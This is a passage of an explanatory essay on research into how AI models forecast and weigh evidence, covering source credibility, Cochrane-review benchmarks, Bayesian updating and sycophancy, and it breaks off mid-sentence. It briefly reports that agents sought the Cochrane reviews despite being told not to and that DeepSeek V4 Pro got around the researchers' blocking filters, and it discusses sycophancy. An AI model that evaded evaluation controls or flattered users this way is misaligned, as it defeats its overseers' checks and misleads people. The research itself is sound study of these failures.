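Encompassing is a poor way to rank individual models. When Vaticinus split the questions in half at random and ranked the models by their weights on each half, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. Estimating what one model adds takes a great many questions, which is also why the AIA Forecaster's interval is wide, from 0.42 to 1.00.

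Consulting several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors. By the formula for correlated experts, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that the best combinations consisted of accurate models that made different mistakes. Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its forecasts were less like the others'.

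### Close agreement is not proof of copying

Dominus found 77 sets of forecasts whose correlation with the market price was above 0.95. Some of those systems may have copied the price, but two good forecasters will agree closely without any contact. A model that had the price, weighed it against other evidence and produced a similar estimate would also end up near it. A system that was not given the price could have found it while searching. Good Judgment describes a test by the *Financial Times* in which an AI system did as well as the market at predicting US interest-rate decisions. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

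A high correlation is especially weak evidence of copying when most questions are nearly settled. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Anyone who follows the news will give low probabilities to the questions near 0 and high ones to those near 100%, so their forecasts will correlate strongly with the market's. The 26 exact matches are much better evidence that GPT-4.5 copied. To confirm it, a researcher would have to change the price in the prompt and see whether the forecast moves with it, just as tests of evidence-grounded accuracy change the data.

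Nearly settled questions also leave little to add. If the market is well calibrated, even a forecaster who knew every outcome could improve on a price of p by only

p × (1 − p)

on average. At a price of 50% that is 0.25, but at 97% it is 0.029. Almost all of the 0.029 comes from the three events in a hundred that fail to happen, so a hundred such questions give a forecaster about three chances to show better judgment than the market. Nor does each of those three prove the market wrong, since events with a 3% chance do occur. An average over all questions mostly hides these few informative cases.

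### From markets to scientific disputes

Ben Stewart wrote on the EA Forum that he was disappointed by how much the models' forecasting performance might depend on access to crowd forecasts, because the appeal of an AI forecaster is that it could answer questions no crowd has considered. Most scientific questions are like this. Gastroenterologists in 1985 had a consensus about ulcers, but nobody had expressed it as a probability, and traders could not make money by correcting it.

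Scientific disputes are also usually about causes, while forecasting questions are about events. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, the Institute tested the models of that time on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another, and they did significantly worse. Researchers do not yet know how far newer models have caught up.

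The main obstacle is that scientific disputes seldom end on a particular date. The question of whether bacteria cause most ulcers had no deadline. Forecasters could have been asked whether a National Institutes of Health panel would recommend antibiotics for ulcers by the end of 1994, but a model could answer that well by predicting how specialists behave, without any view on what causes ulcers. It would have been better to ask about the result of an experiment, such as whether ulcers would return in fewer than half of the patients who were cleared of the bacterium in Marshall's trial. A model that had weighed the early evidence could have got that forecast right years before the specialists changed their minds. Gastroenterologists would also have had to give their own probabilities before the trial, to provide a crowd forecast to compare with the model's.

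## Judging sources by their content or by their appearance

In 1985, a model forecasting the result of Marshall's trial would have had to decide how much to trust each available report. Marshall and Warren had published counts from 100 patients, while Lykoudis had only made claims about some 30,000. A model that judged the reports by their number of patients would have trusted Lykoudis most.

### What judging a source involves

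A careful reader asks several things about a study before deciding how much it should change their mind:

- Could the study have come out against the claim? The treatment trials for ulcers could have, but the Perth counts revealed little about cause either way.
- Is the sample large enough? Chance error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many patients.
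- Do the numbers fit together? A result can be more precise than its sample allows.
- Does the source add anything to the others? Two textbooks that rely on the same trial amount to one source.
- Does it measure what the question asks about? A trial that shows that a drug lowers stomach acid does not show that ulcers stay away.

Answering these questions takes more time and work than judging a source by features that usually accompany good research, such as technical language, exact figures, a calm tone or an expert's name. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) cites experiments in which people relied on such features. Meaningless equations raised non-experts' opinion of a piece of research, and irrelevant neuroscience made flawed explanations more convincing.

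Most people who write like competent analysts are competent analysts, so on ordinary material a model that judges sources by their appearance will reach mostly the same verdicts as one that checks their content. A test that distinguishes the two must include sources that look sound but have flawed content.

### Impossible statistics in a group chat

Pradhan and Goley wrote workplace group chats in which four sources disagree about a number, and asked models for their best estimate. In one scenario, investors want to know what percentage of a company's customers stay with it. A senior partner says 45%, a bank 48% and a business contact 45%, while an analyst on the team says 75%. The analyst's influence on the model is

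(model's estimate − average of the other three) / (analyst's figure − average of the other three)

The other three average 46%, so the analyst's influence is 0 if the model answers 46%, 0.5 if it answers 60.5%, and 1 if it answers 75%.

Only the analyst's message varied. In one version it gave the bare figure. In another it described a sensible method, an analysis of 18 months of records on 2,400 accounts. A third version added a 95% interval of 72% to 78%, and a fourth replaced this with 74.97% to 75.03%, which is impossible. For 2,400 accounts, chance alone produces a margin of about

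1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

on either side. The analyst's interval is nearly 60 times too narrow, and would require about 8 million accounts.

The impossible figures in the other two scenarios were harder to spot. In one, an analyst tests an advertising campaign that ran in 7 of 14 regions. There are 3,432 ways to choose 7 regions out of 14, so the smallest p-value this kind of test can give is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The analyst reports 0.00003. In the other, an epidemiologist estimates how common a disease is and reports a correlation of 0.97 between measurements that are too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

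The researchers first showed each message alone to six models and asked for a statistical review. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. All six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Five identified the impossible correlation at least 75% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20% of reviews. None identified the impossible p-value in more than 23% of reviews. The models also criticized every valid message.

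In the group chat, where the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding impossible statistics to the description of the method increased the analyst's influence 74% as much as adding valid ones did, although impossible statistics should not increase it at all. But technical language that did not suit the problem gave the analyst little more influence than the figure alone.

The 74% is an average over scenarios in which the models behaved quite differently. The next table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, where an equal share would be 25%.

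| Scenario and model | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Customers, Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Customers, GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Disease, Opus 4.5 | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Disease, Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Disease, GPT-5.4 | 61% | 69% | 76% |

In the customer scenario, these three models gave the impossible interval essentially no credit, meeting the standard Pradhan and Goley propose. The other three gave it some. The advertising scenario reveals little about whether models fail to use an ability they have, because they mostly missed that flaw even when they saw the message alone. The disease scenario is therefore the best evidence for the paper's main claim. Opus and Sonnet recognized the impossible correlation at least 96% of the time in a review, yet in the group chat they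 trusted the epidemiologist more with the impossible correlation than with a realistic one.

The models sometimes pointed out a problem with a source and endorsed it anyway. In the customer scenario, the three Claude models questioned the analyst's confidence interval in 15% to 29% of their written reasoning, but still endorsed the analyst in about half to three-quarters of those cases. One run of Opus called the analyst's figure the most rigorous "despite the suspiciously tight confidence interval".

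This is somewhat reasonable, because the other sources gave no method and an analyst who mistyped an interval may still have counted 2,400 accounts correctly. Readers should still mostly trust the 75% if they suspect a typing error, but disregard it if they suspect fabrication. The model should at least tell the investors that the interval cannot be right.

In the same experiment, disclosing a source's conflict of interest changed the analyst's influence by about 0.02 on average, and presenting the partner as senior rather than as a colleague did not change it. Adding a method and valid statistics to the bare figure raised the analyst's influence by 0.45.

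### What a checklist changed

Pradhan and Goley then tried to get the models to use what they knew. Telling them to think critically about all the sources had almost no effect. Telling them to verify that the statistics were consistent reduced trust in valid statistics as well as impossible ones. Finally, the researchers told the models to compare the precision with the sample size, compare correlations with known limits, and check whether the method suited the problem. No real user could have written this checklist without already knowing the answer. The table shows the analyst's influence, averaged over the three scenarios.

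| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
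| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The paper calls the outcome blanket skepticism, because the models that came to distrust the impossible statistics also trusted the valid ones less. Sonnet's trust in valid statistics fell from 0.72 to 0.42, although those statistics passed every check on the list. A likely reason is that asking a model to look for faults makes it more likely to find them, whether or not they exist. The same models had criticized every valid message when asked for a review.

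The checklist made the models more skeptical, but it also made them better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones, so "blanket" is too strong. The gap in trust between the two widened in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4, whose trust in the valid ones hardly fell. A user who doesn't know which flaw to look for would presumably see less of this improvement.

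### What the models represent internally

Pradhan and Goley also examined the internal representations of the two open models. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers. A *probe* is a simple formula that estimates some property of the text from those numbers. The researchers built each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, to see whether the model represents the property similarly across scenarios. A score of 0.5 means the probe does no better than chance, and 1 means it always separates the two kinds of message.

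A probe for whether the analyst's method suited the problem scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, while a probe for whether the statistics were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56. When the models saw the analyst's message alone, however, a similar probe could usually separate possible from impossible statistics, although the difference was reversed in the disease scenario. So in the group chat, the models appear to represent whether a message reads like competent analysis, but not whether its numbers are possible. Pradhan and Goley call the first property the *methodology register*, using "register" to mean a style of language suited to an occasion.

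A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, the researchers scrambled the model's representation of the analyst's message, then restored it one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate came back. The message strongly affected the estimate when the analyst stood alone but had almost no effect when most other sources agreed with the analyst. The results were nearly identical whether the statistics were valid or impossible.

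A plausible explanation is that published statistics are almost always consistent, so a model learning to predict published text gains little from checking them. Later training did not help much. Over four stages of post-training, OLMo's ability to tell possible statistics from impossible ones rose only from 0.02 to 0.06 on the influence scale, while its ability to tell suitable methods from unsuitable ones rose from 0.44 to 0.61.

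These results come from two mid-sized models, and the researchers ran most of the tracing on Qwen with its written reasoning switched off. They also acknowledge that the models may represent numerical validity in a form the probes cannot detect.

### Reaching reviewers' conclusions from the same studies

Few real sources contain an impossible number. More often, a reader has to draw a conclusion from several honest studies of unequal quality. In medicine, specialists do this in systematic reviews, where they collect all the studies on a question, grade their quality and combine the results. Cochrane, an international network of volunteer clinicians and researchers, publishes some of the most respected reviews.

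Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 25 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews, but not the reviews themselves. Their test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions of the form "Is survival higher, lower or the same with treatment A compared with treatment B?" The models choose from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data.

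The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Clinicians under a time limit did better but stayed below 75%. Models improved with size up to about 70 billion parameters and only slightly beyond that. Training on medical text did not help and usually hurt. Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did worse than V3, but a version of Llama trained on R1's reasoning did better than the original Llama. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are probably too low for current ones.

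Two of the mistakes show what combining studies requires. In one question, three trials compared ways for untrained bystanders to give CPR. None found a significant difference in survival, so a model answered that there was no difference. But the reviewers pooled the trials and found that continuous chest compressions improved survival. Suppose that three equally large trials each find an effect 1.2 times as large as its margin of chance error (its standard error). None of them is significant, because that takes a ratio of 1.96. Pooling triples the sample and divides the error by √3, so the ratio becomes

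1.2 × √3 ≈ 2.08

which is significant. A model that counts how many studies found an effect will miss this.

In the other question, one study found that starting HIV drugs early raised the risk of a complication, and another found no significant difference. The model answered that the risk was higher. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because the studies recorded few cases, diagnosing the complication is partly a matter of judgment, and the people who diagnosed it in one study knew which treatment each patient had received.

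The second mistake was typical of the models, which did worst on questions the reviewers had answered "uncertain effect" and did better the more certain the reviewers had rated the evidence. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack skepticism toward weak studies. Telling the models to describe each study's design and grade its evidence did not solve the problem.

The paper's most striking result is weaker support for that conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of the questions when every study agreed with the review and on 41% when none did. But the researchers decided whether a study agreed by showing it alone to DeepSeek V3. So when no study agreed, V3 had already got the question wrong from each one separately, and its 41% on the full set partly suggests that it gained something by combining them.

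### The same task on the open web

A reviewer also has to find the studies. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, test this with SciConBench, a collection of more than 9,000 questions from Cochrane reviews. An agent searches the web and writes a one-paragraph conclusion. A program splits that paragraph and the reviewers' conclusion into single facts and compares them:

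precision = share of the agent's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that it contradicts)

recall = share of the reviewers' facts that the agent covers

Suppose an agent states ten facts and covers half of the reviewers' facts. The review supports six of the agent's facts and contradicts one. The agent's precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and its recall is 0.5. The final score, F1, is their harmonic mean, 0.52.

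The easiest way for an agent to do well is to find the Cochrane review and copy it. Jung's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* reports that agents looked for the reviews even when told not to. The researchers therefore built filters that remove Cochrane pages and anything published after the relevant review. DeepSeek V4 Pro got around the filters by remembering a review's identification number and requesting the text from a medical database, and the researchers then blocked that method too.

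They tested eight models and agents on 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. These are some of the F1 scores.

| Model | No web access | Web without the review | Web with the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.300 | 0.344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.297 | 0.382 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.194 | 0.213 |
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.337 | 0.508 |

The best agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, lost a third of its score when it could not read the experts' conclusion. When the other three models could not read the review (middle column), they did not score much higher with web search than from memory, so reading the underlying studies seems to have added almost nothing. They could remember a good deal because the studies in a new review are often old, and some of the reviews update earlier ones.

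Newer models do better. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 without access to the review, although no model exceeded 0.49 on precision, recall or F1. Jung and colleagues read 20 of the agents' logs and found that the agents had trouble mostly with drawing conclusions, not with searching. In 18 logs the agent made a mistake such as overstating the certainty of weak evidence or inventing the size of an effect, and in 6 it chose poor sources or missed good ones.

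Consumer products had the same problem, even though the reviews were freely available. At least one statement contradicted the Cochrane review in 51% of the conclusions from OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, in 56% of those from Google's AI Overview and in 59% of those from its AI Mode. A conclusion can contain dozens of facts, so even a small error rate in the program that compares them could inflate these percentages. If the program wrongly marked 3% of correct facts as contradictions, it would report at least one contradiction in 46% of flawless 20-fact conclusions (1 − 0.97²⁰). Some error of this kind is likely, because two doctors who checked a sample of facts against the reviews agreed on only 69% of them.

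### What reviewers' conclusions can measure

MedEvidence and SciConBench both use experts' conclusions as the answer key, so they measure agreement with careful experts and would penalize a model that reached a better conclusion. A high score would not prove that a model had weighed the evidence, since o3-deep-research got its best score by having access to the source review. On SciConBench, submitting the reviewers' own conclusion earns 0.95, but nobody has measured how independent specialists would score with the same web access.

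Low scores are more informative. Cochrane's reviewers see the same studies as the model, explain their grading, and rarely reverse themselves when they update a review, so a disagreement is more likely to be the model's mistake than theirs. This is especially likely when the reviewers call an effect uncertain and the model doesn't. A model that answers "higher" in those cases is neither deferring to the experts nor weighing the evidence well, because the reviewers have declined to go beyond the evidence.

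A researcher could test whether a model judges quality by giving it altered versions of the studies. For the HIV question, one version would state that whoever diagnosed the patients did not know which treatment they had received, and another would have ten times as many cases. A model that judges the studies by their content should become more willing to answer "higher" in both cases. This test would not assume that the reviewers were right.

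### Answers with a name attached

Sometimes a model can judge a source only by its label. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and added a sentence such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." In other versions, the nine were friends or other language models. The researchers chose the reported answer at random, so it was right half the time whatever the label. None of the four models (Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1) is among the strongest now available.

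The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when all nine advisers had given it.

| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends influenced the tested models about as much as other language models did. When one expert and one language model disagreed, the tested models changed their original answer in only 7% to 13% of cases, and 81% to 95% of those changes were toward the expert's answer.

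*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested how a description of the author changes models' ratings of a full argument. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contentious topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten descriptions of the author, for a total of 192,000 ratings. With no author named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. When the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China", all four models agreed less. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics.

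One statement argued that Taiwan is a sovereign country. DeepSeek Reasoner gave it 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, so the 0% reflected whether the author ought to have made the argument rather than the argument itself.

### When a label is evidence

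A model that ignored labels altogether would be throwing away information, because experts are right more often than friends. For a reader who has already taken the content into account, the Bayes factor of a label is

P(label | claim true, content) / P(label | claim false, content)

If the reader can check everything that matters, this ratio is close to 1. Someone who has verified every step of a proof learns nothing more from the mathematician's name. Few sources can be checked this fully. A reader can't tell from the text of a clinical trial whether the patients existed or whether the sponsor left three other trials unpublished, so who ran the trial and who paid for it still matter, as with the cancer-drug studies that Goldman cites.

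By this standard, the expert effect that Bajaj and Tiganj found is not irrational in itself. The models could not know that the researchers had assigned the answers at random. On the reading questions, which had two possible answers, nine experts who were wrong shifted Llama's odds toward their answer by a factor of about 2,900. A shift of that size would be justified if the experts were independent and each were right 71% of the time, so it does not show excessive trust in a unanimous panel. Nine language models shifted the odds by a factor of about 40.

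The models can still be faulted for not relying less on experts when they could check the answer themselves. The experts' opinion should have added little on the reading questions, where the prompt included the relevant passage, and more on the general-knowledge questions, which had no passage. Yet the models followed wrong experts almost equally often, 36.5% of the time on the reading questions and 39.0% on the general-knowledge questions. This is only suggestive, because the two sets of questions differ in other ways. A better test would ask the same questions with and without the passage and check whether the expert label has less influence when the passage is there.

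The label in Germani and Spitale's experiment is more clearly a poor reason to change a rating, because an author's nationality has almost no bearing on whether an argument about Taiwan is sound. If anything, a Chinese author who argues for Taiwan's independence is contradicting their own government's position, and people usually take statements against interest more seriously. So even a reader who treated nationality as evidence should not have lowered the rating to zero.

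### The same verdicts for different reasons

With news outlets, a model sees the label and the appearance together. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) showed three 2024 models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B) the homepages of 2,302 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose analysts assess outlets on criteria such as accuracy, corrections and transparency.

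The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini rejected a third of them. The models differed most on outlets in the middle category of a second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check. GPT-4o mini rated 75% of those outlets unreliable, Llama 66% and Gemini about half. All three models rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

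Loru and colleagues asked the models for keywords to explain their ratings. For reliable outlets, these included "neutral tone", "factual reporting" and "local news". For unreliable ones, they included "sensationalism" and "conspiracy", along with words from the homepage such as "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state". A homepage doesn't show whether an outlet corrects its mistakes, so the models could not have applied NewsGuard's criteria to the text they were given. They seem to have reached ratings similar to NewsGuard's by judging tone and subject matter. This would also explain the political slant if right-leaning outlets use more of the words that the models associate with unreliability.

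The keywords are the models' own explanations, though, and may not be the real causes of the ratings. The models may also have recognized well-known outlets and repeated their reputations, in which case they were deferring to the raters rather than judging tone. Researchers could test these possibilities by rewriting a homepage in a calmer style without changing its claims, or by putting the same text under a different outlet's name.

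Models that agree closely with raters today may stop agreeing once publishers learn what the models respond to. Tone helps identify reliable outlets only until unreliable ones change theirs. Pradhan and Goley make the same point about statistics, arguing that anyone who wants a model to repeat a false claim can present it in the style of competent analysis. In their experiments, the analyst was most persuasive when no other source agreed.

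## Changing belief in response to evidence and to pressure

A model can change its answer without good reason because it reads a false claim in competent-sounding language or because a user simply objects. A model that weighs evidence should respond to new evidence but not to mere insistence. Researchers mostly test these two responses separately, and a model can do well on either kind of test without weighing evidence.

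### Measuring a change of belief

A rise from 50% to 67% looks much bigger than a rise from 98% to 99%. But each roughly doubles the odds, so each takes equally strong evidence. To compare such changes, researchers can express the weight of evidence in *decibans*:

weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(Bayes factor)

A Bayes factor of 10 is 10 decibans, and a factor of 2 is about 3.

Suppose a model gives a hypothesis a probability of 50%, then raises it to 80% after reading a result. Its odds have risen from 1:1 to 4:1, so it has treated the result as 10 × log₁₀ 4, or about 6, decibans of evidence. If such results justify only about 3 decibans, the odds should have risen to 2:1, a probability of 67%. Responses to pressure can be measured in the same unit. A model that drops from 80% to 50% because a user asks "Are you sure?" has treated the question as about 6 decibans of evidence against its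 answer.

### Biological hypotheses with a hidden result

Igoe and colleagues use decibans in EDB-Bio, a test published in October 2026 with 96,000 hypotheses from three public collections of biological data. A hypothesis from the first collection is that a certain drug raises or lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. One from the second is that a line of cancer cells needs a certain gene to grow. One from the third is that a DNA variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction. The test works as follows:

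1. The model reads a hypothesis that somebody has tested directly, but the result of that experiment stays hidden.
2. The model gives a probability that the hypothesis is true.
3. The researchers add the result of a related experiment, such as the same drug in other cells, and ask again.
4. They continue until the model has seen up to 16 results, then compare its probabilities with the hidden result.

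Each prompt is separate and leaves out the probabilities the model gave before, so those earlier answers cannot influence the new one. Some of the added results are deliberately irrelevant, and many are inconclusive (88% in the drug data). Specialists ranked the kinds of result by how much each should matter to the hypothesis.

Few specialists are likely to have an opinion about one gene in one cell line treated with one drug, so there is seldom an expert consensus for a model to repeat. The researchers also left out the best-known genetic associations, which a model could easily have memorized. The correct answers come from experiments, so a model gets no credit for agreeing with experts who are wrong.

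### Good ranking and poor probabilities

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well. Given one true hypothesis and one false one, Opus would give the true one the higher probability 75.2% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol would do so 73.7%. (This measure, usually called AUROC, is 50% for random guessing.) But their Brier scores were 0.277 and 0.288, worse than the 0.25 that comes from assigning every hypothesis a probability of 50%.

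The models' main fault was that their probabilities were too low, but this is partly excusable. Igoe and colleagues chose their hypotheses so that half were true, whereas only about 9% of the measurements in the drug data show a significant effect, and cells need the gene in only 9.7% of the gene-and-cell pairs in the second collection. A model using these base rates, with no information about the selection, would have started about 10 decibans too low.

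The results for the separate collections fit this explanation. Opus scored 0.202 on the genetics data, where most of the published associations are positive, which is better than its 0.338 on the drug data and 0.292 on the gene-dependency data. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their ranking worse. A simple formula that adjusted all of a model's probabilities in the same way did much better, but fitting it requires already knowing many of the outcomes.

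### Overreaction and order

The changes in a model's probabilities are more informative than the probabilities themselves, since the weight a model gives to a result does not depend on its starting probability. Igoe and colleagues grouped the changes by size and checked how often the hypotheses turned out to be true after changes of each size. A model scores 1 if its changes are the right size. If it raises the odds by 6 decibans when the actual odds are only 3 decibans higher, its changes are twice as large as they should be and it scores 0.5.

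Every model the researchers tested scored below 1, so all of them overreacted. The open model Qwen3 scored lowest, at 0.13, when it answered without reasoning first. When it moved from 50% to 80%, it should on average have moved to only about 54%. Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less. Some of the apparent overreaction is noise, because the researchers asked each question only once. A model that writes out its probability may give a slightly different number each time, which looks like a response to evidence.

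A model can overreact to single results and still learn little from all of them together, because its large moves up and down cancel out. After 16 results, Opus had moved toward the truth by only 1.4 decibans on average, the equivalent of going from 50% to 58%, and no other model moved less.

On average, the models' confidence rose after supporting results, fell after contrary ones, and changed little after inconclusive ones. They agreed less with the specialists about which results mattered most. On the drug data, for example, Opus gave unusually high weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects and less to measurements of the gene in question. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists' ranking may be wrong in some of these cases. If so, scoring a model by its agreement with the ranking would reward it for deferring to the specialists.

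The order of the results should not affect the conclusion either. If one result supports a hypothesis exactly as strongly as another counts against it, the two together should leave the probability unchanged. Without reasoning, Qwen3 missed the correct sum for such pairs by 7.5 decibans, enough to move a probability from 50% to 85%. It also gave extra weight to early results, as people often do. Letting it reason first reduced this bias by about half a deciban.

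### Training on proper scoring rules

Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3 on the hypotheses, using a *proper scoring rule*. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can expect the best score by stating the probability it really holds, and strictly proper if any other answer can be expected to do worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. If a forecaster's real probability is q and it states p, its expected penalty is

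q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q. With a real probability of 70%, stating 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21 and stating 100% has one of 0.30.

Many natural rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain gap between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring, then for a claim with a 70% chance of being true, the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%. Training would therefore teach the model to exaggerate its confidence. Marking answers right or wrong is no better, because a model that is 70% sure gets the same mark as one that is certain.

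Text prediction also uses a proper scoring rule, so a perfect predictor reproduces a 60/40 split in its sources. But in EDB-Bio, the model has to predict an experiment's result rather than what people wrote, which teaches it how often such claims hold up.

The trained models are called Ibis0. One version states a probability immediately, one reasons first, and one is a classifier, which outputs a single number instead of text.

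| Model | True hypothesis ranked above false one | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50.0% | 0.250 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 70.4% | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 0.288 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.2% | 0.277 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 73.3% | 0.207 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 77.3% | 0.193 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 82.0% | 0.177 |

The version of Ibis0 that answers immediately also scored 0.89 on the size of its changes, close to the ideal of 1. The classifier has the best scores in the table, but it reached only 0.41 on this measure and gave the most extra weight to early results. The model that forecasts best therefore may not be the best at weighing each piece of evidence.

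One reason is that the classifier could sometimes predict the answer with little help from the evidence. On the genetics hypotheses, it gave the right answer an average probability of 73% before it was given any results, and all 16 results added only 5 percentage points. Neighboring DNA variants tend to be inherited together, so an association in the training data can reveal the answer to a different question in the test. On the gene-dependency hypotheses, the classifier started near 50% and gained 18 points, which is much better evidence that it weighed the results.

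### What carried over to a new field

If training on experimental outcomes taught a general skill, it should help in a field the model has not trained on. To find out, Igoe and colleagues trained classifiers on two of the three collections and tested them on the third. The classifiers kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration that training on all three collections had produced. They kept about 10% of the improvement in discrimination on the drug data and none of it on the other two collections.

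Their Brier scores in the unfamiliar fields were 0.254, 0.234 and 0.299, so overall they did no better than a model that always answers 50%. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that even the gain in calibration may be less general than it looks, because half the hypotheses were true in every field. A model that had learned only this fact would seem well calibrated in all three fields but would be badly calibrated in a laboratory where 9% of ideas work out. The experiment gives good evidence that training can improve how a model judges one kind of evidence, but little evidence that training can teach a model to weigh evidence in general.

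A model that can estimate how far each possible result would change its belief can also be used to choose what to test next. The researchers calculated which experiment they should expect to reduce Ibis0's uncertainty most, and the first experiment chosen this way yielded 2.5 times as much information as the one the best ordinary model picked when asked. This comparison favors Ibis0, though, because the researchers measured information by how much the results changed Ibis0's own beliefs. When they instead measured how quickly the probability of the right answer rose, the method did only slightly better than Opus.

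### Agents that gather results and ignore them

EDB-Bio requires a new probability after every result. An agent in the middle of a research task gets no such prompt and has to notice for itself that a result matters. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined how often agents do this. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight fields. Some tasks were mostly procedural, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to test hypotheses, such as working out which ions are in a solution with only a limited amount of it to experiment on.

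The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the agents' records and label each step as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing, judging, updating a belief or committing to an answer. It also marked which steps depended on which. In 68% of the records, the agent gathered a result and did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. Only 26% of the records showed an agent revising a belief because evidence had refuted it, and in 71% the agent never updated a belief.

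The 68% is the share of records in which an agent ignored a result at least once, not the share of results that agents ignored. This was most common in the procedural tasks (82%), where there is often nothing to revise, and less common in the tasks that depended on hypotheses (60%). It is also unclear how high the 26% should be, because an agent whose first hypothesis was right has no refutation to respond to.

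The labels also depend on what the agents wrote, and an agent may use a result without mentioning it. The model that did the labeling was one of the three being tested. The other two were GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from 2025. All three are now well behind the best models.

The agents' success rates are harder to dismiss. On the widest versions of the ion problem and of a similar problem about identifying molecules, even the best agent scored below 60%. An agent had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time in four to six attempts. Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the first steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps helped in the procedural tasks, but in the tasks that depended on hypotheses, agents improved only after receiving nearly the whole solution. The software around the model accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success,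 compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability.

Newer models respond to evidence. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol shifted their beliefs in the right direction on EDB-Bio, and when Zhang and Li altered data to reverse a result, the Claude agents followed the reversal in about three-fifths of runs. But Igoe and colleagues prompted for each change of belief, and Zhang and Li's questions were short and had one decisive statistic. It is still unclear how often current agents revise a hypothesis unprompted, halfway through a long investigation.

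### What a user's objection is worth

*Sycophancy* means changing an answer to please the user, without new evidence. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert describes it as fairly common in current models and warns that constant agreement makes people more confident in ideas that may be wrong.

An objection is not always worthless as evidence, however. Its Bayes factor against the model's answer is

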